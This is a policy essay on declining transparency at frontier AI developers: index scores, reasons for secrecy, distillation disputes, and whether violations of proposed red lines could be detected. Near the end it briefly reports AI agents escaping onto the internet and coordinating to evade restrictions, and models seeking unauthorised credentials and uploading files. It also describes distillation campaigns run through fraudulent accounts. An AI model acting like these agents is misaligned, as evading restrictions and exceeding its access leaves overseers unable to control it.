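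There seems to be no 2026 edition yet. On 13 October 2026, the Brazilian magazine Exame still reported the 2025 results as the latest, in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). Those results cover the models that were flagships in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, so GPT-6 Astra and Muse Spark have no score.

Wan and colleagues expect scores on training data to rise in the next edition, because the European Union now requires a public summary of training content and they matched their questions to the EU's form for it. The rise could be small, since OpenAI's form for Astra includes unnamed datasets.

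### How much of the fall remains

An average can fall without any company disclosing less, if open companies leave the group and secretive ones join. This happened to some extent in 2025. The four newcomers averaged 21.5 points. The five companies that dropped out had averaged in the low to mid 60s in 2024, based on the overall average and the scores of the companies that stayed. One of the five had the top score that year, 85.

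Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The 2025 edition reports that AI21 Labs' score fell by less than 10 points, so its 2024 score appears here as a range.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 67–75 | 66 | −1 to −9 | Company |
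| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | Index team |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | Company |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | Index team |

These nine companies fell by 5 to 6 points on average, so about a third of the headline 17-point fall remains when comparing only the same companies.

Some of that one-third drop comes from a change in who wrote the reports. All nine companies wrote their own in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025. That year, company-written reports averaged 54 points and reports compiled by the index team averaged 25, partly because a company can use its report to disclose facts it has never published. Among the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years, the average fell by less than 2 points.

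I would not put the whole gap down to paperwork, though.

Mistral's flagship had open weights in 2024 and closed weights in 2025, which is a real loss of openness. Wan and colleagues also compared companies on six indicators that outsiders can check, such as whether the weights are public. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 of the six points and the others averaged 3.5, so companies that don't write their own reports also tend to publish less.

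The small average change also hides large gains and losses by individual developers. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, but neither trains models near the frontier. The four frontier developers in the table (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta) lost an average of 13.5 points, although Meta accounts for more than half of their combined loss.

Changes to the indicators make even these comparisons uncertain. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same in 2025. The team reworked 36 and wrote 55 new ones, deliberately making some stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point with a broad description of what its model could do, whereas in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. A company that disclosed the same facts in both years could therefore have lost points. Other changes made points easier to get. For example, a company can now earn some points by saying that it lacks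 a figure and naming the supplier that has it. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), Stanford HAI's announcement of the results, mentions the change in criteria but does not estimate how much of the fall it caused.

Comparing what one company disclosed on the same subject in each year gives better evidence, because the comparison does not depend on the scoring. In the 2024 edition, OpenAI disclosed that it had trained GPT-4 on Microsoft's cloud, but it named no provider for o3. For GPT-4, it had also described how reviewers and automated systems caught people who broke its usage rules, and how it warned, suspended or banned them. Wan and colleagues found much less about this enforcement in the document for o3.

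The 2024 peak needs the same caution as the fall that followed. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same 100 questions as the first edition, but it covered 14 developers instead of ten, and the companies wrote reports for the first time. They disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which explains much of the rise from 37 to 58. Between 2023 and 2025, Meta lost 23 points and OpenAI lost 13, while Google gained 1 and Anthropic gained 10. Of the six companies scored in all three years, Meta and OpenAI were the two most open in 2023 and the two least open in 2025.

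Companies have also become less willing to submit reports. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies contacted (74%) agreed to do so, compared with 7 of 23 (30%) in 2025. The 2025 list was longer and included different companies, but the number of reports still halved. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said its team was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency did not suit companies that sell to businesses, although the three top scorers all sell to businesses. Ten of the companies contacted have no 2025 score. If they are as secretive as the other companies that wrote no report, the average score of 40 overstates the industry's transparency.

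### What the average hides

Every question is worth one point, so disclosing training compute counts the same as publishing terms of use, which every company did.

Someone checking a limit on compute would need at most six of the 100 indicators:

- the model's basic properties, including its number of parameters
- the size of the training data
- the compute used in the final run
- the compute used in the whole of development
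- the length of the run
- the type and number of chips

A company could fail all six indicators and still score 94 out of 100. Anthropic earned no points for compute or for the properties of its data, yet it scored 46, the highest of any frontier developer. Meta scored 31, but it had published Llama 4's parameter count, number of training tokens and chip hours, which is enough to estimate the compute. Meta's disclosures are therefore more useful for enforcing a compute limit, even though the index ranks Anthropic higher.

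AI21 Labs is a similar case. In 2024 it disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens with 6 × 10^23 FLOP. In 2025 it disclosed neither figure for its new model and still came third, with 66 points.

Even a single indicator can mislead. Meta reported to the index in 2024 that it had used 16,000 A100 chips. In 2025 it gave the type of chip and the total chip hours but left out the number of chips. Wan and colleagues list this as a partial step backwards, but the 2025 figures are more useful for estimating compute, because chip hours already combine the number of chips with the length of the run.

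For a ban on a particular design, such as the recurrent depth reportedly used in Astra, the most useful indicator is whether the developer has published a detailed description of the architecture. Five of the 13 companies had done so in 2025. OpenAI, Google and xAI had not.

The scorers record whether a company has disclosed information but do not check whether it is true. They also assess only a released flagship model, so a company could train a forbidden model in secret without losing a point.

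### Training code and data

The AI Index tracks whether developers release the code they used to train a model. Stanford HAI reports that more than 90% of notable industry models in 2025 were released without training code. According to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), developers most often released models in 2025 through an online interface that limits what users can do with them.

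Training code would let outsiders examine a developer's method and try to repeat it, but they don't need it to check a compute limit. A figure for a single year cannot show whether developers used to release more.

The same chapter of the AI Index includes a ranking by the company Artificial Analysis that scores individual models on how freely people can use them and how much their developers disclose about methods and data. Only two models, K2 Think and Olmo 3 32B Think, earned any points for disclosing pretraining data, and neither came from a frontier developer.

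## Why developers withhold: rivals, lawsuits and theft

OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for disclosing so little about GPT-4. Copyright suits have since given developers a third reason, and the securities law on selling shares to the public has given Anthropic a fourth. All four are good reasons to keep some facts secret. A training recipe could save a rival months of experiments, and a list of data sources can become evidence in court. But total training compute, the number someone checking a compute limit needs most, would be of little use to a rival, a plaintiff or a thief.

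### What a rival would save

Cottier and colleagues' middle estimate is that more than half of the compute used to develop a model goes to trials and failures rather than the final run. The final pretraining run accounted for only a fifth of what IBM spent on Granite 3. A rival with the finished recipe could skip many of these trials. It would gain most from details the public rarely asks about, such as which data mixtures failed or how engineers rescued an unstable run.

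Publishing a method can save competitors a lot of research. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind, then Google's sister company, trained more than 400 models to learn how to divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and training tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* reported that developers had been building models too large and training them on too little text. DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, beat the company's Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and had used about as much compute. Any competitor could apply the result without repeating the experiments, and Meta's researchers built on it for the first Llama models a year later.

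A parameter count also has some commercial value. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so a rival or large customer who knew the count could estimate what an answer costs the developer and compare that with the price. This is a fair reason to hide the size of a model on sale today, but a poor one for a long-obsolete model such as GPT-4, whose size OpenAI is still not known to have published.

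Secrecy also works less well against rivals than against the public, because researchers change employers and take what they know with them. CNBC obtained PaLM 2's parameter and token counts within six days of the model's launch, and a competitor with contacts at Google could presumably have learned them sooner.

Companies believe that publishing even summary figures can help their rivals. When OpenAI released a measure of how well its base models predict text, Pachocki wrote that it "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", according to thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter on AI. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the release showed such numbers can't be that commercially sensitive. Calvin is probably right that the competitive harm is bearable, but it isn't necessarily small, since Pachocki argued that safety outweighed it.

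### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. Developers routinely do this with their own models, as Meta did when it trained Llama 4 Maverick on outputs from Behemoth. The dispute is about companies distilling a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude, saying they had made more than 16 million exchanges with it through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the three had bought access from resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace any account Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

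The distillers then sent Claude huge numbers of similar prompts, all aimed at a few skills such as coding and using software tools, and collected the answers as training data. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against set criteria, and these grades supply the reward for reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

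The alleged scale grew quickly. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) describes a later Anthropic report that named seven Chinese developers. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. It attributed 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, compared with 150,000 in the February account. Alibaba's operators allegedly added a fixed instruction to every request to make Claude show its reasoning before it answered, then used the records to train Alibaba's Qwen models.

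Others made similar accusations. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports an 8 September advisory from the National Security Agency and other US agencies. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that on 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation. OpenAI had found related activity across more than 15,000 users and traced a core group to people linked to Moonshot.

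Outsiders cannot check most of this. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports further claims from anonymous sources, but notes that nobody has independently published the server logs, account records or training data that would establish them. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Anthropic also has a policy interest, since it cites the campaigns to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China. EconoTimes notes that the disclosures do not show how much of China's progress depends on distillation.

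Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote a reply in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times from Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime. Tian called the accusation against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said that distillation was widely used, which is true but does not answer the charge of using fraudulent accounts. Anthropic later included SenseTime on its list of seven.

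In the prospectus for its share listing, Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, according to a Barron's article carried by Mint. That share of its $33 billion revenue for the first nine months would be roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

Most of that money probably did not come from the distillation Anthropic has counted. In the later report, Anthropic attributed a total of about 190 million exchanges to Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu. To bring in $1.7 billion, each exchange would have had to cost about $9. Opus 4.6, one of the models Alibaba allegedly targeted, has a list price of $25 per million output tokens, so $9 would buy about 360,000 tokens, or several novels' worth of text. The counts cover only part of the year, and Anthropic may have missed some campaigns, but the gap is wide.

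Customers can also break the terms without distilling anything. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, Anthropic barred companies, wherever they operate, that are more than half owned by firms based in places such as China. A Chinese-owned business in Singapore that uses Claude to answer customer emails would break the terms. Mint says only that the 5% to 7% is "likely to include" other AI developers.

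However large it is, distillation is a weak reason to withhold technical facts. A distiller needs the model's answers and, above all, its written reasoning, not the parameter count, the training compute or the names of the data sources. The defences that work are in the product. IBTimes UK reports Anthropic's claim that early evidence showed new safeguards cutting data harvesting by around 90% to 99%. Distillation therefore justifies hiding a model's raw reasoning and checking who holds an account. It also makes a secret training recipe less valuable, because a rival can copy some of the results without it.

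### Copyright suits

A list of training data can help an author sue. The first Llama paper named Books3, a collection of pirated books, among its sources. In July 2023 the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors sued Meta for copyright infringement, and their complaint relied on that list. Eleven days later Meta released Llama 2 without naming its data sources. The gap is too short to show that the suit caused the change, but Meta's lawyers almost certainly saw the connection between disclosing sources and being sued.

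The same authors sued OpenAI on the same day, using information the company had published. The GPT-3 paper gave the size of the "Books2" collection but not its contents. The plaintiffs used that size to estimate that the collection held about 294,000 titles, and argued that only pirate libraries had ever offered so many books online.

US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful copyright infringement. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a suit over pirated copies. Its prospectus lists copyright disputes over training among its business risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

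Anthropic had never published a list of Claude's training data, but that did not protect it from that suit. Evidence it had to hand over in the case showed that it had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. The judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, a legal exception to copyright, but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. A developer that buys or licenses its books therefore has much less to fear from publishing a list. Authors would most want to see the data of the developers that have the strongest legal reason to withhold it.

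Without disclosure, authors have few ways to find out whether a model was trained on their work. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, explain that a model can memorise a text without reproducing it, so questioning the model cannot settle what it was trained on. They distinguish several levels of disclosure. The lowest is a written description of the data, which is roughly what California's AB 2013 and the EU's AI Act require. Above that is a lookup service that would tell people whether a particular document was in the training set. The highest is access to the full dataset.

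A lookup service that let authors check whether their work was in the training data would give them the evidence they need for a lawsuit, while revealing little to rivals about how the developer had mixed and filtered its data. If a developer objected to such a service more strongly than to a written description of the data, it would more likely be worried about lawsuits than about rivals.

None of this applies to the size of the dataset. A figure such as Llama 3.1's 15.6 trillion tokens doesn't reveal which books or websites were used, and someone estimating compute needs only the total.

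### The quiet period

Anthropic has had a newer legal reason for caution since 26 October, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share listing. Mowshowitz wants the company to publish figures on its base models, as OpenAI did, but he concedes that the law may prevent this for now.

Securities law restricts what a company may say outside its prospectus for some weeks around a share listing, and Mowshowitz says this quiet period lasts until 14 December for Anthropic. He also cites Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which lets investors sue if a prospectus contained a false statement or left out an important fact. If Anthropic published a new measure of its models' progress weeks after listing, he argues, shareholders could ask why the prospectus had not included it and challenge every choice that went into the calculation.

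That is a plausible reason for Anthropic to delay publishing a new figure that is hard to define. But it cannot explain why the company had kept the sizes of its commercial models secret for more than three years before the filing. The risk of a suit under Section 11 will continue after the quiet period ends, but Anthropic could reduce that risk by putting the figures in the prospectus.

Microsoft, which has been listed for decades, followed OpenAI in publishing the equivalent figure for its own model, which shows that a listed company can publish such a number. The comparison is imperfect because Microsoft was not selling new shares at the time.

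Securities law also forces developers to disclose information. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* reports that the filing's table of contractual obligations stayed blank through five confidential amendments and the first public version. On 2 November Anthropic filled it in, with a total of $895.4 billion. Mint reports that the long-term commitments are mostly for computing and that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September. Investors therefore know a good deal about Anthropic's future spending on computing, but they cannot tell from these figures how much compute went into any one model.

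### When publication helps attackers

The security argument for secrecy predates GPT-4. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out much of it in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), where he separately considered openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expected more openness to be mostly good in the short term, partly because it spreads useful technology.

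Bostrom worried about the time when developers are close to building very advanced AI. A developer with a long lead has time to stop and make its system safe. If it has published its science and code, its rivals will be close behind, and it may lose the race if it takes any precaution that slows it down. Bostrom thought openness about capabilities could have the same effect. He was more confident that developers should be open about their safety measures and goals.

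This argument implies that developers in a close race should keep their training recipes secret. Whether they should also withhold total compute is less clear. A rival that sees a very large figure may decide to build something larger, but silence can also mislead rivals into racing if they believe an inflated guess, such as the early estimate of 17 trillion parameters for GPT-4.

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked a narrower question in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020): when does publishing research help people who want to misuse it more than people who want to stop them? Computer security researchers often publish software flaws, because the maker can then issue a fix. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI researchers could not assume the same would hold for their work. The answer depends on several things:

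- whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway
- whether they are able to use it
- whether publication leads more people to work on a defence
- whether an effective defence exists
- how easily the defence can spread

The danger of publishing a technical detail depends partly on whether developers can fix the harm it enables. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines in days, but there is no such fix for convincing false text. A method for stripping a model's safeguards is therefore dangerous to publish if developers have no remedy. A parameter count is no use to an attacker, but regulators and researchers could use it.

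Some experts fear that other developers will copy the recurrent depth reportedly used in GPT-6 Astra, and a full description would help them do it. But OpenAI could say whether it used the design, and how many times a token passes through the repeated layers, without explaining how it made the training work. That would be enough for someone checking compliance with a ban.

### Theft of weights and secrets

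Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for much tighter security at AI laboratories in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wanted to keep the weights of future models and algorithmic secrets from China and other states. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that let a developer get more capability from the same amount of computing power. He considered protecting them more urgent than protecting the weights, because researchers were already working out the methods for the next generation of models. He thought security at the leading companies was nowhere near good enough to stop a determined state.

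His reasoning treats methods and chips as substitutes:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Aschenbrenner thought the secrets could be worth a tenfold increase in computing or more. A country that stole a tenfold improvement could do with 20,000 chips what would take 200,000 with the old methods. Export controls on chips would be much less effective. His remedies included strict vetting of staff, data centres cut off from outside networks and work in secure rooms of the kind intelligence agencies use.

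*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American policy research institute RAND, examines how developers can protect model weights from theft. It identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's systems and defines five levels of security. The highest level is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states, and according to the report, developers cannot reach it without help from governments. Its recommendations include keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and watching for disloyal employees.

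AI developers have had technical secrets stolen. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. Neither thief would have had much use for a published parameter count, because an intruder can learn little from it beyond the rough size of the weights file.

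Critics of lockdown don't dispute that weights need guarding. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that secrecy would leave a small group inside one company to find the flaws in a very dangerous system, and would give the company's leaders power that nobody outside could check. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani, Singer and colleagues draw on computer security, where experience suggests that hiding how a system works protects it poorly. They propose publishing general information about risks and giving the affected companies advance notice of specific flaws.

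These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a developer could vet its staff, isolate its data centres and keep its methods secret while publishing the total compute used in each finished training run.

### Which facts are worth hiding

OpenAI gave the same two reasons for everything it left out of the GPT-4 report, but some of the withheld facts would reveal far more than others. The table lists them from least to most sensitive, although where data sources belong depends on whether the developer obtained the data lawfully.

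| Fact | What a rival would gain | What an attacker would gain | Legal risk to the developer | Case for secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total training compute | A sense of the developer's efficiency | Almost nothing | Low | Weak |
| Parameter count | An estimate of running costs and profit margins | The rough size of the weights file | Low | Moderate while the model is on sale, weak afterwards |
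| Data sources | Leads on useful data | Places to plant harmful text | High if the data was pirated | Mainly legal |
| Architecture | Designs worth copying | Little without the weights | Low | Strong for details, weak for an outline |
| Training recipe | Months of saved experiments | Help in building a similar model without safeguards | Low | Strong |

Few attackers could afford the hardware needed to use a training recipe, so the security case for hiding recipes is mainly about rival states and companies. In practice, it therefore overlaps heavily with the commercial case.

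The best argument for hiding total compute is that a rival could compare it with public test scores. If a model scored well after an unusually small training run, the rival would learn that its developer had found a better method, and might look for it. A figure rounded to the nearest power of ten would reveal much less. An upper bound, like the one Anthropic gave for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could be enough to show that a model is under a legal compute threshold.

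Developers also advertise their computing power when it suits them, as OpenAI did with the number of GPUs used to train Astra. A rival can infer the scale of OpenAI's ambitions from that number about as well as from a FLOP count.

### The California report and the companies' answer

Bommasani and colleagues wrote their report after California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked three scholars in September 2024 to advise the state on AI. They accept that transparency can conflict with privacy, security, trade secrets and innovation. But they argue that AI companies have not yet reached the "Pareto frontier", the point where more of one of these values means less of another, so companies could disclose more while sacrificing little or nothing else.

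To protect trade secrets, Bommasani and colleagues propose that developers publish only what their competitors already know, since the public would benefit and the developer would lose little. Developers could give sensitive commercial information to the government instead, provided it can keep the information safe. Bommasani and colleagues answer the complaint that reporting is a burden by saying that companies already produce much of the information for their own use. Total compute is a clear example, because a developer has to plan and pay for every large run.

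The argument has two weak points. First, outsiders cannot easily tell what competitors already know, and the developer has a strong incentive to claim that they know nothing. Second, the report's five priorities for disclosure are data acquisition, safety practices, security practices, testing before release and the effects of models in use, which leaves out compute and parameter counts. The reasoning applies to those at least as well, but the report does not make that argument.

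It also predicts that openness about safety practices will protect careful companies from lawsuits. Disclosing data sources has the opposite effect in copyright cases, because a more complete list gives plaintiffs more evidence. A developer could accept all of Bommasani and colleagues' safety recommendations and still have a selfish reason to hide its data.

The companies answer that outsiders underestimate how much small disclosures reveal. xAI took this position to court in December 2025, when it sued California over AB 2013, arguing that the law forced it to give up trade secrets about its training data and violated its right to free speech. According to Shen and colleagues, the law requires high-level summaries that cover, for example, the kinds of sources and whether they include copyrighted work. xAI's trade-secret claim is more plausible for an unusual source that rivals have not found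 than for the fact that a model learned from web pages and books.

The free-speech objection would be weaker still against a rule that required only a compute total. Bommasani and colleagues note that US courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure rule when the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the burden on the company is not excessive. A developer might dispute how to count failed runs or the compute used for a teacher model, but a regulator could settle both questions when defining the total.

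## How a forbidden project would come to light, and what silence now tells

Most AI red lines are still proposals, but some governments have banned particular uses of AI. The EU, for example, has banned social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour. People harmed by a forbidden use may notice it and complain. A ban on building a certain kind of system is harder to police, because the work happens inside a company and outsiders may see nothing until the company announces it.

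### The proposed lines

Two policy organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) at the United Nations. It asks governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including Pachocki of OpenAI and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. The organisers give examples of possible lines but do not endorse any specific one. One example would forbid AI systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. Another would forbid deploying systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction.

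Governments have struggled to agree even on older questions, such as autonomous weapons. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that UN talks on these weapons ended on 21 November 2026 with a decision to keep discussing a possible accord until 2028.

Other campaigners want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people at nearly every mental task. One of them, the Future of Life Institute, has collected more than 71,000 signatures for a prohibition that would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely, and strong public support for doing so.

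In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to that effect, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass Congress.

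The bill's definition of superintelligence is vague, and the sponsors' summaries of it differ. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The later release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers systems that exceed human performance across most domains. A company could announce a remarkable model and honestly deny that it met either definition, but it would have much less room to argue about the compute threshold.

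*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a stricter draft treaty for the United States, China and any other countries willing to join. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22.

### What would give a breach away

Outsiders would need a different fact to detect a breach of each line.

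| Red line | Published fact that would expose a breach | Do frontier developers still publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| A ceiling on training compute | Total compute, or the parameter and token counts needed to calculate it | Mostly not, though Meta gave enough for Llama 4 in April 2025 |
| No fully automated self-improvement | How much AI research the models do, and which steps people still control | In part: Anthropic publishes a share, using its own definition |
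| No self-replication | Tests of whether a model can copy itself to another machine, and reports of real attempts | Sometimes, mainly for released models |
| No help with mass-casualty weapons | Results of biology and chemistry tests with the safeguards switched off | Usually for released models, but sometimes late |

The worry that secrecy makes breaches harder to detect rests on four premises:

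1. Developers that cross a red line publish the work.
2. What they publish is enough to identify the breach.
3. Developers now publish much less of this information.
4. Nothing else fills the gap.

The decline in openness has done little to make violations harder for outsiders to detect if violators would have hidden their work anyway. Publication also matters less if inspectors or employees would expose a breach.

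### Would a violator publish?

Scientists have announced forbidden work before. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos whose genes he had edited, although Chinese guidelines prohibited this. He presented the work in online videos and at a conference in Hong Kong, apparently expecting credit for a scientific first. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. He revealed the breach himself, but the public learned of it only after the births.

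AI companies also have strong reasons to announce what they have built, since they need customers and investors. A ban would weaken those reasons and could itself stop violators from publishing. He may not have expected prison, but a developer that broke the ban in the Sanders–Casar bill would know that its staff risked long sentences and that the company risked what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

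Openness before the ban would still give outsiders a baseline. If every developer had published its compute up to the day the ban took effect, outsiders would know roughly how capable a model of a given size should be. They would then have reason to ask for an explanation if a company's next model was far better than that, or if the company suddenly stopped publishing.

But a baseline goes out of date quickly. Scher and colleagues point out that developers get more capable models from the same amount of compute as their methods and data improve. A legal model from 2026 could therefore look suspicious when judged by figures from 2022. A ban adopted now would also start with very few recent figures from the leading companies. Lawmakers could partly fix this by requiring developers to report how much compute they had used for their existing flagship models when the ban took effect.

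Some violators would not publish because they would not know about the breach. In July 2026 more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found a way onto the internet and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office. A model could likewise break a rule against self-replication without its developer's approval or knowledge.

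A developer may also have no product to announce. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean muy peligrosos* (2026) describes a debate at Anthropic and OpenAI about keeping future frontier models for internal use. A company that used a model only to speed up its own research would not have to tell customers about it.

A developer running a forbidden project might still want credit for its results. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, with help from a research version of Claude. The public therefore learned that Anthropic had a very capable model before they could use one, but they did not learn how the company had built it.

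Violators are therefore most likely to publish when a line is vague or carries no penalty, and least likely when they face prison.

### Would the publication identify the breach?

A few published numbers can be enough to show whether a model exceeded a compute ceiling. Meta's published figures show that Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would have been at almost four times the Sanders–Casar threshold. Llama 4 Maverick, at about 2.2 × 10^24, would have stayed under that threshold but exceeded the draft treaty's.

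An upper bound is less useful because it settles the question only for thresholds at or above it. Anthropic's statement that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model would put the model outside the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The statement does not show whether the model was below 10^25.

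Even a chip count can show whether a training run broke a compute ceiling, if the ceiling is low enough. OpenAI said it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs. If each ran only as fast as Meta's chips did for Maverick, about 260 trillion operations a second, they would pass 10^25 FLOP in under five days. They would need more than 14 months to reach 10^27, so the chip count alone would not show whether Astra had broken a ceiling that high.

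Self-improvement is harder to judge, even from a precise number. Scripps News reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's research and development, up from almost nothing in February 2026. Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task when it takes the task from a general instruction to a finished result, while a human mainly reviews and approves the work. About 30,000 AI agents work inside the company at any time.

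Under the example in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, this would probably be legal, because people still authorise the work. But approval can become a formality without changing the 26% figure. Outsiders would learn more from how often reviewers reject or substantially change what Claude produces.

A rule against self-replication should be easier to apply than one against "power-seeking". *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, compares the two. Copying a model is an identifiable action, whereas a system that gathers more computing power may just be doing what its user asked. The essay recommends defining what is clearly acceptable and clearly forbidden, then using individual cases to narrow the grey area between them.

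Self-replication tests have also been published for some time. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI disclosed that an outside group had tested whether GPT-4 could replicate itself and found it ineffective at doing so.

Tests for dangerous knowledge are often inconclusive. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* cites an independent analyst who studied OpenAI's published biology results for o1-preview, an earlier reasoning model. The analyst could not tell whether the model met the company's own definition of high risk, partly because the multiple-choice tests were only a proxy for real laboratory work. Even if a model has dangerous knowledge, its developer could argue that good safeguards make it comply with a rule that forbids only deploying a system that helps people make weapons.

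### How much has publication shrunk?

Frontier developers now publish less about compute and architecture, but they have started to publish more about how their models behave. Anthropic's automation figure is new, and Scripps News reports that OpenAI disclosed six previously unreported incidents in September 2026. These included models seeking credentials they were not authorised to have and uploading files to the public internet, both of which a model might do if it were trying to copy itself.

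Developers can stop these voluntary disclosures at any time, and no common standard covers them. Google and OpenAI had both promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models. Yet Transformer reports that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, and that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published the model's safety results. During those weeks, Google's customers could use the model while the public did not know whether it had dangerous abilities.

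So the premise that publication has shrunk holds for a compute ceiling or a ban on a particular design, but it is too broad for the other lines.

### What silence tells outsiders

A developer that keeps quiet attracts attention when most others publish, but outsiders learn very little from its silence when hardly any do.

Suppose 20 of 400 developers (5%) have crossed a red line, and 19 of those 20 (95%) say nothing about the fact that would expose them. The other 380 comply, but some of them keep quiet for ordinary commercial reasons. The table shows what happens as more of these compliant developers keep quiet.

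| Share of compliant developers that are silent | Silent developers in total | Violators among them | Chance that a silent developer is a violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57 | 19 | 33% |
| 25% | 114 | 19 | 17% |
| 50% | 209 | 19 | 9.1% |
| 90% | 361 | 19 | 5.3% |

The general formula is:

P(breach | silence) = (b × v) / (b × v + (1 − b) × c)

Suppose the probability that a developer is in breach is 5% before anyone knows whether it is silent, and that 95% of violators are silent. Learning that the developer is silent raises that probability to 33% if 10% of compliant developers are also silent, but only to 5.3% if 90% of them are.

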